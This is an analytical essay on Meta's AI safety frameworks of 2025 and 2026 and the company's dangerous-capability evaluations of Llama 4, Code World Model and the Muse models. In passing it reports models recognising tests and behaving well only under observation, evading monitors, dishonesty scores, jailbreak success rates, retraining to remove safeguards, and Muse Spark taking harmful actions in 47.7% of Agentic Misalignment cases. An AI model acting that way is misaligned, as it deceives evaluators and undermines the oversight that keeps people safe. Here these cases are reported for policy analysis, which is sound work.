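Meta's 2025 policy does badly by these standards. Meta told its testers to account for the possibility that a model might deceive them, but had no plan for keeping control of a deceptive model. Stelling and colleagues also found that Meta committed to stress-testing safeguards only for models it was not considering for external release.

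Stein-Perlman traced the disagreement to the commenter's belief that nothing a current AI company was likely to do could prevent a catastrophe if it built systems much smarter than humans. Stein-Perlman disagreed, and so cared about small differences in how well companies prepare. The commenter then allowed one possible exception, AI control, which means getting useful work from an AI safely even if it is trying to undermine its developers. But they were not convinced that doing well on today's safety tests made a company any more likely to succeed at control.

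Meta would not clearly compare better if companies were judged by their stance on regulation. The Future of Life Institute counts that stance as one of ten indicators in its grade for information sharing. In 2026, Meta got a D+ in that category, compared with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These grades are only weak evidence of the companies' stances on regulation, since the other nine indicators measure different things.

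Meta had written that it "will stop development" of a model at critical risk, and Anthropic had also promised to pause in some circumstances, so the commenter went too far in saying that no company's policy committed it to stopping or slowing down if risks became too high. But later events support the suspicion that such promises were weak. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic, unlike Meta, published a long explanation when it removed its commitment.

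## Whether the framework shaped what Meta did

For most of 2025, there is little sign that Meta's policy changed what the company tested, published or held back. In 2026 Meta rewrote the policy, published much fuller safety reports and at first kept its new Muse models closed, but in October it published the weights of one of them. Stein-Perlman wrote in 2025 that he did not expect companies' test results to have much effect on their safeguards or on what they trained and released.

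### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025, two months after it published the framework. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta said it had tested whether the models could help with biological threats and cyberattacks, but did not share the results. The model card, which documents the model, did not even give a conclusion about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. He guessed that the tests were "probably really bad", but said nobody outside Meta could know because the company would not say what it had done.

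This did not clearly break the policy. In the 2025 text, Meta said only that it planned to keep sharing "relevant information" about its evaluations, through documents such as model cards and research papers. It did not promise to publish scores or a model's risk level. But Meta had reported some tests for dangerous capabilities in its Llama 3 paper, before the policy existed, although Stein-Perlman thought the tests perfunctory. The public learned less about the dangers of Llama 4 than about those of Llama 3, and outsiders could not tell whether Meta had followed the policy internally.

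### Why Stein-Perlman distrusted Meta's tests

Meta's earlier cybersecurity tests gave Stein-Perlman a reason not to take the company's word. When Meta ran the second version of CyberSecEval, the one test its 2025 policy names, the models scored low. Meta concluded that language models had "a ways to go" before they did well on it, and that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence.

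Other researchers reran the tests with basic elicitation, letting the model reason step by step before answering and giving it tools. On one test the score rose from 5% to 100%. Hacking usually involves trying something, seeing how the program responds and correcting mistakes, which a model cannot do if it has to answer at once. A real attacker would let the model work through the problem, so Meta's low scores were weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve.

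Stein-Perlman concluded that Meta could not infer from these scores that its models were far from dangerous. Meta may still have been right, because a model can solve a small exercise and be unable to break into a defended network. But in CyberSecEval 3 Meta listed the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation and then used the same method again.

Both versions came out before the 2025 policy, in which Meta promised to account for the tools an attacker might add. Keeping that promise would have dealt with much of the problem, but without results for Llama 4, nobody outside Meta could check whether the company had kept it.

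Stein-Perlman found similar faults at companies that published more results than Meta. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it counted several attempts instead of one. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from a newer Claude model, although METR had already got 0.51 from an older one. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model still could not give novices meaningful help with biological threats. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to publish their results, explain how they interpreted them, and say what results would change their minds.

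### Code World Model

Later in 2025 Meta published the weights of Code World Model, a model for programming, along with a "preparedness report" on its dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman called it Meta's best evaluation report so far. According to his summary, Meta tested the model, found it less capable than other open-weight models, and inferred that it could safely publish the weights.

This applies the policy's baseline, since a weaker model adds little for attackers who can already download a stronger one. Meta also made its comparison with models whose weights were already public, which is fairer than a comparison with a rival's filtered service. When a commenter asked whether the approach was new, Stein-Perlman recalled that Meta's framework had suggested it. He also recalled that Meta had previously argued that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, not that specific other models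 were stronger. He thought the change might be partly because Meta's earlier releases had been closer to the frontier.

The policy may well have influenced how Meta justified this release, but it is harder to argue that it influenced the decision to release the model. The 2025 policy covered models that matched or exceeded the best in existence, so a model weaker than other open ones probably fell outside it. Meta deserves some credit for testing the model anyway.

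Stein-Perlman called the tests "Meh" but thought they might be acceptable because Meta only had to show that the model was weaker than others. If poor elicitation halves every model's score, for example, the ranking stays the same, although the scores can't show that a model is safe in its own right. The comparison fails if the testers elicit more of one model's capabilities than another's.

Stein-Perlman objected more strongly to Meta's assumption that a malicious user would not be "an expert in large language model development". Because of this assumption, Meta did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model to remove its safeguards or add harmful skills. He called the assumption "totally wrong" for a model with open weights, because a single expert could retrain it and publish the result for everyone else.

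He was less sure that the mistake changed the conclusion. Models generally don't refuse the tasks in most of Meta's tests, so removing the refusals might not affect the scores. Retraining for dangerous skills might not matter either, because people can do the same to existing open models. But this holds only if the existing models stay ahead after the same retraining, and a model that scores lower because its developer gave it less training in some field might catch up quickly.

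Overall, he praised Meta for doing more than it had for Llama 4, but criticised it for doing poorly, and worse than other companies. Among the post's background points, he wrote that "Meta's safety framework is ~meaningless" (roughly meaningless). He gave no argument for this there, but his earlier objections to the thresholds and the stop rule suggest his reasons. If he meant that the policy had no influence, Code World Model is a small counterexample. But the policy gave Meta an argument for releasing that model, and none of these 2025 releases shows the policy stopping Meta from doing something it wanted to do.

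### What Meta changed in 2026

The second version of the policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, is dated 7 April 2026. It at least partly addresses several of Stein-Perlman's objections, but Meta lists the changes without saying what prompted them.

| Subject | 2025 policy | 2026 policy | Effect on Stein-Perlman's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of risk | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Whether it could "substantially contribute" to one, though "uniquely enable" remains as one route to the critical level | Partly meets his objection, because a rival's similar model no longer automatically excuses Meta's |
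| Existing AI in the baseline | Included | Excluded when Meta decides which outcomes count, but still available to control groups in uplift studies | Partly closes the loophole |
| Critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Makes the rule easier to trigger but weakens the consequence |
| Risk assessment | No numerical cut-offs | Some cut-offs, and a public report for each frontier release | Largely meets his complaint about missing details |
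| Elicitation | Allow for tools an attacker might add | Provide suitable tools and generous computing budgets, and retrain models that Meta may release openly | Meets his complaints about CyberSecEval and Code World Model, if Meta follows it |
| Mitigations | Four brief examples | Examples of minimum refusal rates, and tests against attackers suited to the type of release | Adds detail, but some of the minimums are low |
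| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons | Loss of control as well | Covers a danger he considered more serious than misuse |

The new policy also applies to more models. It covers any model likely to be more capable than Meta's own earlier models in one of the dangerous areas, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Meta can no longer exclude a model just because its competitors have more capable ones.

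Meta's plan for models at the critical level is less clear than the table suggests. Meta does not define the "acceptable levels" of risk at which it may continue development, and elsewhere it promises to continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also says that the security needed for some of these models is incompatible with active development, which seems to imply a halt. But it dropped the 2025 rule that only a small number of experts could have access to a critical model, and now promises "heightened access controls".

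Meta's example minimum refusal rates leave much to its judgment. For models above moderate risk, the example minimum is to refuse or safely answer 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test about information that could help someone develop biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks on the safeguards, so a system could pass even if attackers got unsafe answers to more than half of their requests. Meta says it may raise the minimum for more capable models or riskier releases.

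For loss of control, Meta focuses on the risk that it might become unable to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it in use. A model could cause the first failure by recognising tests and behaving well only during them, and the second by disabling or evading its monitors. Testers look for these abilities and for a tendency to use them. But one of Meta's example limits is looser than xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty, which Stein-Perlman ridiculed. On the same test, MASK, Meta requires an honesty score of at least 40%, which allows dishonesty in up to 60% of cases. Unlike xAI's limit, Meta's is one part of a larger assessment.

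### Muse Spark

Meta announced Muse Spark the day after the date on the new policy. The model was proprietary, unlike the Llama family, although Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). People could use Muse Spark through the company's assistant, Meta AI, but could not download it.

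Meta promised at the time to publish reports on its tests, its reasons for releasing models and the shortcomings of its evaluations. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the announcement. The report comes much closer to what Stein-Perlman had asked for. Meta tested a version of the model without refusal training, published scores beside those of competitors, and explained how it reached each risk level.

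Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons. The model did substantially better than human experts on biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta could not rule out that it would contribute substantially to a threat scenario. Meta then added refusals, ways to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time, and judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. It rated cybersecurity and loss of control as moderate or lower even without these safeguards.

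The high rating is notable because Meta could have argued, as it had for Code World Model, that similar help was already available. It compared Muse Spark with an unnamed open-weight model on three sets of tasks that an attacker might find especially difficult. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on chemical threats, 50.0% on biological threats and 92.0% on carrying out an attack. The open model scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0%. Meta did not use the loophole that Stein-Perlman had found, which is the best evidence that the revised policy, or the thinking behind it, made a difference.

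The evidence for the safeguards is more mixed. Meta AI refused 98.0% of the requests in BioTIER, above the 80% minimum. Meta presented this as better than its competitors, the closest of which refused 95.4%, but it compared its complete product with models accessed through APIs, without any extra protections in the competitors' own apps. In a broader test of attempts to bypass safeguards over several turns of conversation, attackers succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

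Meta again left out malicious retraining, this time with good reason, because users did not have the weights. One of the outcomes in its policy is a model helping well-resourced experts develop new biological weapons. Meta thought this model might pose similar risks there, but it postponed a full assessment, which it said future deployments would trigger.

Muse Spark came close to a limit in Meta's new policy. On a test called Agentic Misalignment, it took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. The policy gives 50% as an example of the highest rate Meta would accept once a model has certain capabilities. Meta published that figure a day before it announced Muse Spark, so it may already have known the result. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the rule constrained Meta, though the timing does not prove that Meta chose the limit to fit the result.

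Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models, also found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta's follow-up found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three tested for dangerous capabilities or was decisive for the launch. Meta disclosed this itself, a clear improvement on Llama 4.

It is still hard to say how much of this was due to the policy. Meta tested the model, found a high risk, added safeguards and then released it, which fits the policy well. But Meta also had commercial and legal reasons to make its assistant refuse questions about weapons. Some of its caution also went beyond the policy. Meta had rated the cyber risk too low to require specific safeguards, but the default version of Meta AI refused 30.3% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 11.0% for the model alone.

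### From closed models back to open weights

Meta kept using the same approach as it made the models more capable and more widely available. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* kept the same risk ratings for a version that reasons for longer and coordinates several AI agents. In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API. The model solved 92.9% of the practice hacking challenges in a test called Cybench on the first attempt, up from 65.4%. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could no longer rule out a high cyber risk before safeguards, so Meta added protections suited to the API. The rate of harmful actions on the Agentic Misalignment test fell from 47.7% to 1.1%.

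Meta still rated the risk of losing control as moderate or lower. The following month it reported unexpected autonomous behaviour by its agents during cybersecurity testing, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit...*

On 12 October 2026, Meta released its most capable models yet, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. It announced in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that developers could use Muse Wonder through its API and that both models were available in its coding product. It also published a model card. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would release the weights.

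Three days later, Meta published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open. This was a harder test of the policy than the closed releases. In February 2025, Stein-Perlman had understood Meta to be promising not to publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. Meta had since rated both Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Its safeguards for those models relied partly on monitoring users, which Meta cannot do when people run a model on their own computers.

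Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes additional safety training and "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". Further training can remove such safeguards, so they are not enough on their own. The release could still be justified if the open version lacks the dangerous capabilities even after attackers retrain it, or if its safety training is unusually hard to undo. Meta could also argue that other open models already give attackers as much help, but this would rely on the baseline that Stein-Perlman criticised. Meta does not say in the announcement which argument it relied on, but refers readers to a model card for detailed results.

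Meta said that the model met the thresholds for release in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta used a different name for the framework in April, so the thresholds may have changed too. It also said that a full evaluation report would be available soon. Meta also published its report on the original Muse Spark after launch. If that report had exposed a problem, Meta could have changed or withdrawn the model, but it cannot do this with weights that people have already downloaded.
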